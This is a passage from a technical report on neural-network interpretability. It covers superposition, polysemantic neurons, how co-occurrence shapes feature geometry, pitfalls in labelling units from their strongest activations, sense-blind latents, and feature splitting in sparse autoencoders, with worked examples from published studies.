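These calculations assume that features are independent, but features in real text are not. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models on sets of features that were always active together and on sets in which only one feature could be active at a time.

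When the model had enough dimensions, it placed features that occur together at right angles, so they did not interfere. With fewer dimensions, it placed them as close together as possible, so that each raised the other's reading instead of lowering it. If the features were also active often enough, they merged, and for features a and b the model kept only the combination (a + b)/√2 and lost the difference between them. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions, since they could then share a line without cancelling. In a model with two sets of three co-occurring features in three dimensions, the features often formed an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set.

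The statistics of the data therefore influence which features share a dimension, so two networks with similar training data may well put the same unrelated features together. This means researchers can't rely on training a second network and checking which groupings fail to reappear, a test that would identify incidental groupings if they were random. *Signal in the Noise* reports that GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, another small language model, both contain pairs of SAE latents that are unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other, and that some of the patterns are common to both models.

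In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used real text to study the effect of co-occurrence. Each feature represents one of 10,000 common words and is 1 if the word occurs anywhere in a chunk of Wikipedia text and 0 if it doesn't. They trained the ReLU toy model on about 1.6 million of these chunks.

In this model, interference is often helpful. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the model reconstructs it with a value of about 0.2 instead of 1. In normal text, words such as "December" overlap with it and push the value up. When a passage mentions December but not Christmas, the ReLU and a negative constant suppress most of the false signal. If a passage mentions every month, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. "Beatles" depends even more on context. The model can recover almost nothing of the word when it appears alone,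 but in real passages it explains more than half of the word's variance, mainly because other words about the band occur nearby. The value reconstructed for a rare feature may therefore be inferred largely from the features that usually occur with it.

The same mechanism produces geometry that looks meaningful. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as sports, verbs and proper names, and the science cluster contained separate groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The months formed a circle, because January occurs more often with December and February than with August. Even words whose variance the model mostly failed to explain landed in the right clusters, so a word can sit among related words without the model representing it accurately.

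This is in some tension with the earlier finding that co-occurring features are placed at right angles, but much of the difference is explained by how many dimensions the model has. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, and as the model grew, the directions for the months moved towards right angles. The clusters returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Giving each word its own direction of length one makes the total squared length about 10,000, whereas using only the 200 main patterns of co-occurrence makes it about 200 in the idealised linear case. Weight decay therefore favours shared directions.

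SAEs can also mix co-occurring features, which is called feature hedging (see the section on absorption). *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes this mixing to co-occurrence itself rather than to correlation.

### Why closeness is weak evidence

Associative sharing can produce nearby directions, as with lying and disapproval of lying, so closeness alone does not show that two directions are instances of one abstraction.

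Distance is just as hard to interpret. A text is usually in French or German, rarely both, so the toy models suggest that the two languages would have opposite directions, even though both are instances of the same general idea. A network might also give two related features separate dimensions because both are important.

Even independent features can end up sharing a direction. Shi and colleagues mention a calculation by Tom McGrath for the model with two features and one dimension. When both features are important and often active, training can end with w₁ and w₂ both near 1/√2. The value of h then rises with either feature, so it can't be used to tell which one was active.

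Geometry can also reflect what a network does with its features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one large US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the network had no pattern of co-occurrence to copy, but it still arranged the cities as a map. A linear probe trained on the coordinates of some cities predicted those of the others with an R² of 0.98. Removing everything except the map coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only the coordinates lowered it to 22%.

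The map of cities comes from the task and the circle of months comes from the statistics of the text, though the two look alike on a plot. The model with the circle never has to use the order of the months. A language model could still learn a circle of weekdays from co-occurrence and then use it for arithmetic, and Engels and colleagues found that Mistral 7B does use its weekday circle this way. So a researcher who finds two close directions should first check how often the features occur together. Closeness that co-occurrence can't explain is better evidence of a common abstraction, but only an intervention can show that the network uses the features in the same way.

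### Polysemantic units without a shortage of room

Features can share a neuron even when there are enough neurons for all of them. Rotation is the simplest cause. In the earlier example of two features at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, each feature still has a capacity of 1, because capacity depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them.

Applying a function such as the ReLU to each neuron separately favors features that align with individual neurons. But Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that several features can still end up on one neuron by chance, and that training can then keep them there. They call this incidental polysemanticity and connect it to mixed selectivity, neuroscientists' term for similar responses in brain cells. Incidental polysemanticity and superposition are both possible causes of what this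 report calls incidental sharing.

*Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier account of the same research, describes the mechanism in a toy model with n features and at least as many neurons. The model is similar to Elhage and colleagues' model, but it has no constants bᵢ, and training penalises the sum of the absolute activations.

1. The weights start at random values, so each feature happens to have a stronger connection to one neuron than to the others.
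2. Reducing the reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every nonzero weight by the same amount. Strong connections therefore grow and weak ones disappear, until each feature has a single neuron, usually the one it started out closest to.
3. Two features may have the same strongest neuron. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron.
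4. If the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU in the readout hides the interference, just as it does for h = f₁ − f₂. Nothing then pushes the features apart, and both keep the neuron.

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. A given pair starts out with the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m, and with opposite signs half of the time, so the expected number of shared neurons is

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

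With 256 features, this predicts 64 shared neurons out of 256, and 4 out of 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the trend, and the constant of one quarter was roughly right. Adding neurons therefore reduces collisions only slowly. Collisions become unlikely only when the number of neurons is on the order of n², about 65,000 here.

The final weights for a colliding pair are the same as in the superposition example, with one feature at +1 and the other at −1. Each feature has a capacity of one half, so a fractional capacity doesn't show that the network ran out of room. The total capacity is more informative. In the case with 256 neurons, about 64 neurons would hold two features each, 128 would hold one, and 64 would hold none. The capacities would add up to about 192, leaving a quarter of the layer unused. But calculating this total requires knowing all the features, which nobody does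 for a real network.

How often such collisions happen in large models is unclear. The toy model's training data never had two features active at once, so sharing a neuron did no harm. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that the effect would weaken greatly, and perhaps vanish, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that unrelated features seldom do in practice, but agreed that they should measure this. The penalty is also uncommon in the training of modern networks, but they found that random noise in the neurons can produce the same result.

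### Which inferences fail

A neuron can be polysemantic even if its features are not in superposition, and overlooking this is the most common mistake. The features may be orthogonal but not aligned with individual neurons, or two of them may have ended up on the same neuron even though the layer had neurons to spare. The neuron may also respond to a single quantity that an observer mistakes for a mixture, such as x + y in the multiplication example.

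Superposition doesn't guarantee polysemantic neurons. If there are more features than neurons, some neuron has to respond to more than one feature, but those features may seem related to an observer. In the word model of Prieto and colleagues, the months overlap with one another, and a linear readout still recovers them with an R² of 0.98. A unit that responded to November, December and January would look like a monosemantic "winter" unit. That label would suggest a shared abstraction, although the overlap might come only from words that occur in the same passages.

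We can also infer little about a layer from one neuron that represents a single feature. When Elhage and colleagues gave their toy model a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, some of the trained networks had both neurons that represented one feature and neurons that represented several.

The way to remove polysemanticity depends on its cause. A wider layer helps if the network has too few neurons for its features, but it doesn't fix rotation, which calls for a better choice of axes. For chance collisions, *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests copying the shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise and training for a few more steps. With luck, each copy would then keep one of the two features.

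## What a unit's responses can show

Researchers usually label a unit by collecting inputs that activate it and looking for a property those inputs share. The inputs can be enough to reject a proposed property, but confirming one is harder because many properties can fit the same inputs.

### The neuron for cats and cars

The best-known polysemantic neuron is unit 55 in layer "mixed4e" of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) studied it with optimised images, made by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the neuron's activity. One such image may show only part of what a neuron responds to, so they made several at once and penalised similarity between them. The images for unit 55 showed cats, foxes and cars.

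Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) later described the neuron in *Zoom In* as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The optimised images contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they conclude that the neuron isn't responding to anything cats and cars have in common.

AISafety.info explains how to test whether a neuron that responds to cats and cars represents a property they share, such as sleekness. If it does, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should also activate it, and they should appear in images optimised to activate it strongly. The article says researchers have run experiments like this on similar neurons and found that only cats and cars activate them, but it doesn't name a study. *Zoom In* gives only the optimised images as evidence and doesn't report a test with photographs of snakes and ferrets.

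The optimised images are still good evidence against sleekness. The procedure can produce any image, so if a smooth, shiny curve were enough to activate the neuron, adding whiskers and fur would have been unnecessary. However, optimisation searches for the strongest responses, so it provides little evidence about weak ones. The penalty on similarity can also introduce irrelevant details, such as the eyes mentioned in *Feature Visualization*. A direct test would use photographs of snakes, ferrets and polished kettles, along with some of muddy, boxy cars. The neuron should respond only to the first group if it detects sleekness, and only to the cars if it detects "cats or cars".

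Olah and colleagues also traced the car signal through the network's weights. A neuron two layers before unit 55 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. Its connections to the next layer spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Because the network detects cars separately before mixing them with dogs, these neurons can respond to both without detecting a property the two share. Olah and colleagues attribute the mixing to superposition. Their trace makes incidental sharing more plausible for unit 55 too, although it involved different neurons.

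Separate inputs alone don't show whether a unit represents a shared abstraction or combines features incidentally. The same network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other and then both feed neurons that respond to either. On a wiring diagram, this also looks like two signals added together. But "a dog's head, whichever way it faces" is a rule that covers new cases, and treating both directions alike should help a network that has to name the breed.

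Olah and colleagues had seven kinds of evidence that another group of neurons detects curves. They used optimised images, photographs and artificial curves, and rotated real examples until a neighbouring neuron responded instead. They also worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, checked that later neurons used the output to build circles and spirals, and wrote a working replacement by hand. They say this evidence still doesn't fully rule out a rare second kind of input. The published case for unit 55 relies mostly on optimised images and photographs.

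### Broad responses that follow a rule

Some units respond to inputs that look even less alike than cats and cars but share an obvious subject. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one in the image network of CLIP, an OpenAI system trained to match images with their captions. This neuron responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, and images of the written word "spider". By comparison, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text. A simple visual property can't explain the Spider-Man neuron, because a photograph of a costume and a printed word share no useful pattern of lines or colours.

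The limits of the neuron's subject are less clear. The neuron also responds to real spiders, which share a word with Spider-Man, and to other characters from his films and comics, who often appear with him. Some of its responses may therefore reflect surface sharing or associative sharing rather than the abstraction.

Goh and colleagues measured this kind of spread for CLIP's Donald Trump neuron by labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. So the label is reliable for strong activations, but a weaker activation may only mean the image shows an associate such as Mike Pence. In a sample of 50 neurons from the same layer, they judged 38 interpretable and 9 polysemantic, and could not interpret the other 3.

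There is also some evidence that CLIP uses written and pictured examples in the same way. OpenAI describes a "finance" neuron that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. The dollar signs may also act through other neurons, so a swap intervention on the finance neuron alone would be stronger evidence.

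Templeton and colleagues give the similar example of a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet for backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system. They trained the dictionary only on text, but the latent also responds to images of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewellery with a concealed USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. Steering with this latent made the model write a backdoor, with a variable called "socket_backdoor".

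One rule that covers all of this is "something that secretly gives someone access". The rule also fits images, which played no part in training the dictionary, and this is much better evidence than another passage about backdoors would be. But "spying equipment" and "hidden things" fit the images too. Testing the latent on images of a security camera in plain view and a present hidden in a wardrobe would help to separate these rules. Templeton and colleagues describe only images that activated the latent, so their examples don't show where it stops responding.

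The same study has a better-designed test of another latent, which was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. Each new input in this test distinguishes between possible rules for when the latent is active.

| Input | Latent active? | Rule that this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and Scheme, two other programming languages | Yes | Errors in Python |
| The same misspelling in ordinary English | No | Spelling mistakes in general |
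| Division by zero | Yes | Spelling mistakes in code |
| A function told to repeat something −1 times | Yes | Spelling mistakes in code |

The remaining interpretation is that the latent represents something like "an error in code". Increasing its activation on correct code made the model predict an error message, and making it strongly negative on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the fault.

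These tests mainly measure specificity, meaning whether the property is present when the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure sensitivity, or how reliably the latent is active when the property is present, because an unbiased range of examples is difficult to generate. They suspect that other latents represent other kinds of coding error (later sections on splitting and absorption explain how this happens).

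Unexpected responses can also help correct a label. The "transit infrastructure" latent responds to trains and ferries, but also to wormholes and, weakly, to mechanical instructions about which "through-holes" to use for particular parts. Wormholes and through-holes fit "a way through something" better than "transit infrastructure", which gives some support to the suspicion that the latent has more to do with crossings than with transport.

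### Why the strongest examples mislead

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model. One of its 768 coordinates, number 221, seemed easy to label within each dataset, but the label changed from one dataset to another. The sentences that activated it most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs on the website Quora, sentences that began with a date in Wikipedia, and sentences about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases in novels.

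To find out how common this is, they collected the ten sentences with the highest values for each of 25 coordinates, which they call neurons, and for each of 33 random directions. They also made 29 sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Two people looked for patterns in each set without knowing whether its sentences had been chosen for their high values or at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
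|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The patterns for random directions were also about as strong as those for neurons, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences, compared with 6.8 for neurons. Across the four collections of text, a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

Clustering explains much of this. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from one cluster. Suppose one collection contains recipes near the point (3, 1) and football reports near (1, 3). Along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the recipes have a value of 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.0 and the football reports 2.6. The ten strongest examples will all be recipes, so a researcher will conclude that the direction represents recipes. Another collection contains contracts near (2, 2)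 and love letters near (−1, 3), with values of 2.8 and 1.0, so the same direction will seem to represent contracts. The strongest examples along almost any other direction would also come from one cluster.

Some directions did have a more stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value increased. They found such trends in 27% of the word-neuron pairs they tested in novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia collections. About 6% had the same trend in both, compared with roughly 3% if the trends in the two collections were unrelated. Most of the trends in one collection didn't carry over to the other.

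The experiment is small, and Shi and colleagues note that it lacks confidence intervals. A rough 95% interval for the difference between neurons and random directions runs from 19 percentage points in favour of neurons to 22 in favour of random directions. The coordinates also come from BERT's output vector, not from a layer where single coordinates are special. For image models, *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

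The result shows that a pattern in the examples that activate a unit most strongly is poor evidence that the unit represents that pattern, since an arbitrary direction would usually have one too. It doesn't show that neurons are generally no better than random directions. Korznikov and colleagues used partly random SAEs to show that automated scores have a similar weakness. To support a label, a researcher needs to check the unit on text from other sources, on inputs that activate it more weakly, and on inputs that should not activate it.

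### Describing a unit by several concepts

The strongest examples can also conceal polysemanticity. If a neuron responds a little more strongly to cats than to cars, its top ten images may all be cats. PRISM, a method by Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, addresses this by giving each unit several descriptions:

1. It runs a large collection of web text through the model and takes 1,000 passages spread across the top 1% of the unit's activations.
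2. A second model turns each passage into a vector that reflects its meaning, and a standard algorithm sorts the vectors into five clusters.
3. A language model reads the 20 strongest passages in each cluster and writes a short description of what they have in common.

PRISM then uses the similarity between the five descriptions to measure polysemanticity. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the similarity was 0.38, and a person who saw the same clusters rated their coherence at 0.40. For a latent in a Gemma model, all five descriptions were about time, and both scores were high. Seven people rated eight units in all, so this is only a preliminary check.

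To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten passages that fit it and compared them with 1,000 random ones. The score is the probability that a fitting passage activates the unit more than a random one does, so a useless description should score about 0.5.

| Units | Best method with one description | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
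| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| SAE latents in GPT-2 small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE latents in Gemma | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column favours PRISM because it had five attempts. With only ten passages per description, the score of a useless description has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the best of five such descriptions would score about 0.61 on average. The results for neurons are still clearly above this, so at least one description usually captures something real. The results for SAE latents are not. (A latent is often exactly zero, and the score counts ties as failures, which may explain how the average for Gemma fell below 0.5.)

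However, all five descriptions have to work to show that a unit responds to five concepts, so the average description matters more than the best one. In Llama, the average description was barely better than chance. The number of clusters is also fixed in advance, so the algorithm divides the passages into five even if the unit responds to only one thing. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters may miss important concepts. When they allowed more clusters, the best description improved and the average one got worse. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also divide a neuron's activations into groups by meaning, but they then check each description against the neuron's activity and revise it. Their descriptions predicted activations better than descriptions written in a single pass.

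Both methods group inputs by meaning, so neither can show whether different groups have a common explanation. If a neuron responds to the written word "bank", PRISM would probably put passages about loans in one cluster and passages about rivers in another, then report two very different concepts. It might do the same for a unit that represents a real abstraction with varied instances, such as the backdoor latent.

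### Same word or same meaning

Ait Hou and Hwa studied the "bank" problem directly in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, the source of the earlier figures on sense-blind neurons. They wanted to know how much of the overlap between two uses of a word comes from its written form and how much from its meaning. Their design varies the two separately. For "bank", it might use pairs like these:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
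|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "Her bank approved the loan" and "His bank raised its fees" | "Her bank approved the loan" and "The river bank flooded" |
| **Different word** | "Her bank approved the loan" and "Her lender approved the loan" | "Her bank approved the loan" and "The old violin broke" |

For each pair, they compared the neurons' activity at the two target words ("bank" and "lender", for example), mainly using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of activity point in the same direction. The activity for "bank" and "lender" should be more similar than the activity for the two senses of "bank" if the neurons respond mostly to meaning, and less similar if they respond mostly to spelling.

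The lexical ratio summarises the result:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

If the average similarities were 0.5 and 0.3 for the two quantities on top, and 0.6 and 0.2 for the two below, R would be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. This does not mean that spelling accounts for half of the overlap. Suppose that unrelated words have a similarity of c, that sharing a word adds w, and that sharing a meaning adds m. Then

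R = ((c + w) − (c + m)) / ((c + w + m) − c) = (w − m)/(w + m)

The word's share is w/(w + m), which equals (1 + R)/2. An R of 0.5 therefore means 75% comes from the word and 25% from the meaning, and an R of 0 means the two contribute equally.

Ait Hou and Hwa tested 407 nouns and verbs in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, the word's share of the overlap fell from about 87% in the first layer (R = 0.74) to about 65% in the last (R = 0.29). In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. Sharing a word also produced more overlap than sharing a meaning in a separate test with 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences.

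The effect seems robust, but it may overstate how little these networks' responses depend on meaning, for at least two reasons. First, most of the nine models process text from left to right. When they reach "bank" in "Her bank approved the loan", the only context is "Her", which doesn't show which kind of bank is meant. BERT and ELECTRA, which process the whole sentence at once, separated the meanings more sharply in the middle layers, although sharing a word still mattered more than sharing a meaning. Second, synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing (a lender need not be a bank), so the comparison understates the effect of meaning.

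The formula also assumes that the effects of word and meaning add up. Ait Hou and Hwa found departures from this assumption of less than 0.04, which they call small. In LLaMA-2-70B, however, the difference between the two middle conditions is only 0.041, so the exact value of R for that model is less reliable than the order of the conditions.

They also argue that the effect doesn't come only from the networks' input, because R is higher in the first layer than in the raw vectors that represent each token. But in GPT-2 the difference is small (0.74 against 0.71), and R then falls to 0.63 in the second layer. In BERT and ELECTRA, R is below the input's value from the first layer on. These results fit a simpler account, in which the word's identity is present at the input and gradually matters less as the network computes the meaning.

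### What the sense-blind units detect

Ait Hou and Hwa then looked for the same problem in SAEs. They call a latent sense-blind for a word if it is active for both senses and its average activations for the two differ by less than half a standard deviation. Between 18 and 36% of the latents active on a word met this definition, depending on the model and layer. A dictionary with four times as many latents did no better.

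They conclude from this that these latents represent a word form rather than a concept. But the definition doesn't require a latent to respond to any particular word. A latent for nouns, for words near the start of a sentence, or for formal writing would be sense-blind for "bank". To show that a latent detects the word "bank", they would also have to show that it is usually inactive on other words. They used such a criterion for neurons, but not for SAE latents.

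In Ait Hou and Hwa's main example, one latent in GPT-2 responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick", "dance" and "cell". It is active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatically written label is "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". They reasonably reject this label, since such words don't make up half of ordinary text, and say the latent represents lexical form instead.

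The evidence doesn't support this label either. Picking out one of 407 equally likely words takes almost nine bits, while knowing whether this latent is active provides at most one. If a latent responds to both "church" and "kick", knowing that it is active isn't enough to determine which of the two was written. It might represent something broad, such as being a noun or a verb, or something with no simple description. To find out, researchers could test it on function words, invented words and the same word in different positions.

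The case for neurons is stronger but has a similar problem. To find neurons that detect a word's form, Ait Hou and Hwa chose those that responded specifically to one word and consistently across all its sentences. About two thirds of these neurons were sense-blind, which they present as a check against circularity because the selection didn't use sense labels. But the sentences included both senses, so requiring consistency favours sense-blind neurons by excluding those that respond much more to one sense.

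Probes identified the sense 91% of the time from sense-selective neurons, far more often than from sense-blind or randomly chosen ones. They identified the written word about equally well from all three groups, so the sense-blind neurons are not especially informative about it. In a separate test on 20 words, probes identified the sense with 89.8% accuracy from the most selective quarter of neurons and still reached 83.6% from the sense-blind group. Many neurons that each distinguish the senses poorly may together distinguish them quite well.

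Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether the model uses these neurons by ablating each group and measuring the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text.

| GPT-2 neurons ablated | Change for sentences with sense A | Change for sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
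| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Ablating neurons selective for one sense mainly affected predictions for that sense, which supports the distinction. The effect is convincing for sense B, but for sense A it is smaller than the change from ablating random neurons, which improved the predictions for unclear reasons. Ablating sense-blind neurons had very little effect on predictions for either sense. This is expected if they carry no information about the sense, but also if the model barely uses them. To show that they represent the written word, the experiment would need to measure something that depends on spelling, such as whether the model can still complete a rhyme.

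This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than Ait Hou and Hwa draw. Written words are a major source of overlap, but it is less certain how many units detect word forms. When they corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for their form detectors in GPT-2, only 6.5 to 10.4% of the neurons it had flagged changed category. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covered only the top 50 neurons for each word.

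Their design is useful beyond spelling because it can separate a latent's response to a concept from its response to the words that usually accompany it. For a latent labelled "deception", researchers could collect lies and honest statements, each with and without words such as "lie" and "trick". If the latent represents deception, it should respond to both kinds of lie and to neither kind of honest statement. If it represents vocabulary, it should respond to honest statements such as "I would never lie to you" but not to lies that lack such words. If it responds to both kinds of lie and also to honest talk about lying, it might combine two features or represent a broader topic. Its responses alone would not show which, so the researchers would have to find out how the model uses it.

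## Feature splitting: when one feature becomes many

A researcher who doubts that a latent represents one thing can train a wider dictionary, with more latents, on the same activations. Often several narrower latents replace the original. For example, a latent for bridges and tunnels might split into one for bridges and one for tunnels. This split doesn't show that the original was a mixture, because training also divides real categories, for reasons unrelated to how the network uses them.

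### One latent, then three, then many

Let N be the set of tokens that activate a broad latent, and let N₁, N₂, …, Nₖ be the corresponding sets for k latents in a wider dictionary. The broad latent has split into these k latents if

N ≈ N₁ ∪ N₂ ∪ … ∪ Nₖ

and the sets on the right hardly overlap. For example, a latent active on 1,000 tokens might give way to three that are active on 600, 290 and 100 of them. (In feature absorption, the subject of the next section, the broad latent survives but has gaps.)

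Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) named feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of several sizes on a one-layer language model. The smallest, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a pattern the researchers found only after noticing that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces.

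Templeton and colleagues compared three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. The one with 1 million latents had one latent for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so widening a dictionary adds new latents as well as splitting old ones. When Bricken and colleagues followed latents for mathematical and scientific text from one dictionary size to the next, some split and others merged, so the definition above describes an ideal case.

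### Does a split expose a mixture?

One argument is that a wider dictionary has separate latents for A and B, and its latents are the network's own units, so the broad latent never represented one thing.

Separate latents show that the activations for A and B differ. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU latent can isolate a set of inputs only if a flat boundary separates their activations from all others. But activations also differ between members of a real category. A language model has to distinguish a comma from a full stop, for example, because different words follow them.

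Whether a dictionary separates A from B also depends on how common they are. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of latents that were ever active. The largest dictionary had about 12 million such latents, so the threshold was roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need about a billion active latents. Two cities may therefore get separate latents because people write about them often, regardless of how the network uses them.

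The argument also assumes that a network with separate representations of A and B has no representation of what they share. The base64 latents are evidence against this. Bricken and colleagues found that the letter and digit latents raise the probability of largely the same tokens. The main exception is that the model gives a digit a lower probability when it follows another digit. They think this is because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The narrower latents reflect a difference in the model's predictions, but "base64" was still a good description of what they had in common.

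### Why training divides real categories

A small example shows how the sparsity penalty can split a category. Suppose a network represents commas as (4, 3, 0, 0), full stops as (4, 0, 3, 0) and question marks as (4, 0, 0, 3), and all three are equally common. Later layers use the first coordinate the same way for all three, so it represents punctuation in general. Each of the other coordinates represents one mark. The table compares three dictionaries, using the SAE loss from the first section with λ = 0.1 and unit-length decoder directions.

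| Dictionary | Activations on a comma | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, along the average of the three vectors | 4.36 | 6 | 6.44 |
| Four latents: punctuation, comma, full stop, question mark | 4 and 3 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Three latents, one along each vector | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |

If the dictionary has room for only one latent, a broad punctuation latent gives the lowest loss. With more room, the loss is lowest with a separate latent for each punctuation mark and no broad one, because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one activation of 5 than for activations of 4 and 3. Training a Top-k SAE favors a similar split, since a comma then uses one of the k active latents instead of two.

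Now suppose the same three vectors represent cats, cars and poems. The first coordinate is a direction that these unrelated features happen to share, and no later layer uses it on its own. Every number in the table stays the same, because the loss doesn't depend on the later layers. Training therefore splits a real category as readily as a group of unrelated features. The geometry doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since the three narrow latents have a cosine similarity of 16/25 = 0.64 with one another in both.

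Shi and colleagues describe a more extreme case from Makelov and colleagues. The data came from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was two. But a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, for every penalty weight they tried up to about 7. Presumably the extra latents help describe where a point lies within its cluster.

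The same work gives an example from GPT-2 small, where the task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The order of the two names has only two possible values, but it was split across at least ten latents. Each latent was active on a small set of sentences with no recognisable theme, and these sets mostly did not overlap. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that these latents have different roles in the network.

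Splitting can also divide a continuous quantity among several latents. According to Shi and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B represents years, which it places along a curve. Most of the dictionaries they tested had some latents for decades and others for the final digit. A label such as "the 1980s" could then be accurate for one latent without revealing that the network represents a timeline.

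### Latents that stay whole

The opposite inference is that a latent must be one of the network's true units if it survives when the dictionary is widened. Bricken and colleagues give this some support with their conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If they are right, a latent should stop changing once it matches one of these features.

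A latent may persist in a larger dictionary only because that dictionary still isn't wide enough to split it. Small dictionaries often contain latents that respond to every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. These puzzled Bricken and colleagues, since the model could handle a single token without using this layer. In larger dictionaries, they found many "P" latents for different contexts, with different effects on the output. A latent could also persist because it combines two features that always occur together, since separating them would only add to the sparsity penalty.

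Latents can even become less basic as the dictionary grows. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The paper defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. A "blue square" latent could persist in every larger dictionary without belonging to such a set.

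One test of completeness moved latents from a larger dictionary for GPT-2 small into a smaller one. In a dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the next smaller dictionary, which had 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents generally improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Other latents mostly duplicated what was already there. Some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble separate latents for "blue" and "square".

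To find out whether an SAE's latents could be broken down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on its 49,152 decoder directions. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

| Latent | Some of the parts found by the meta-SAE |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
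| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

A language model that saw only descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. These results are good evidence that dictionaries of different sizes represent much of the same information at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

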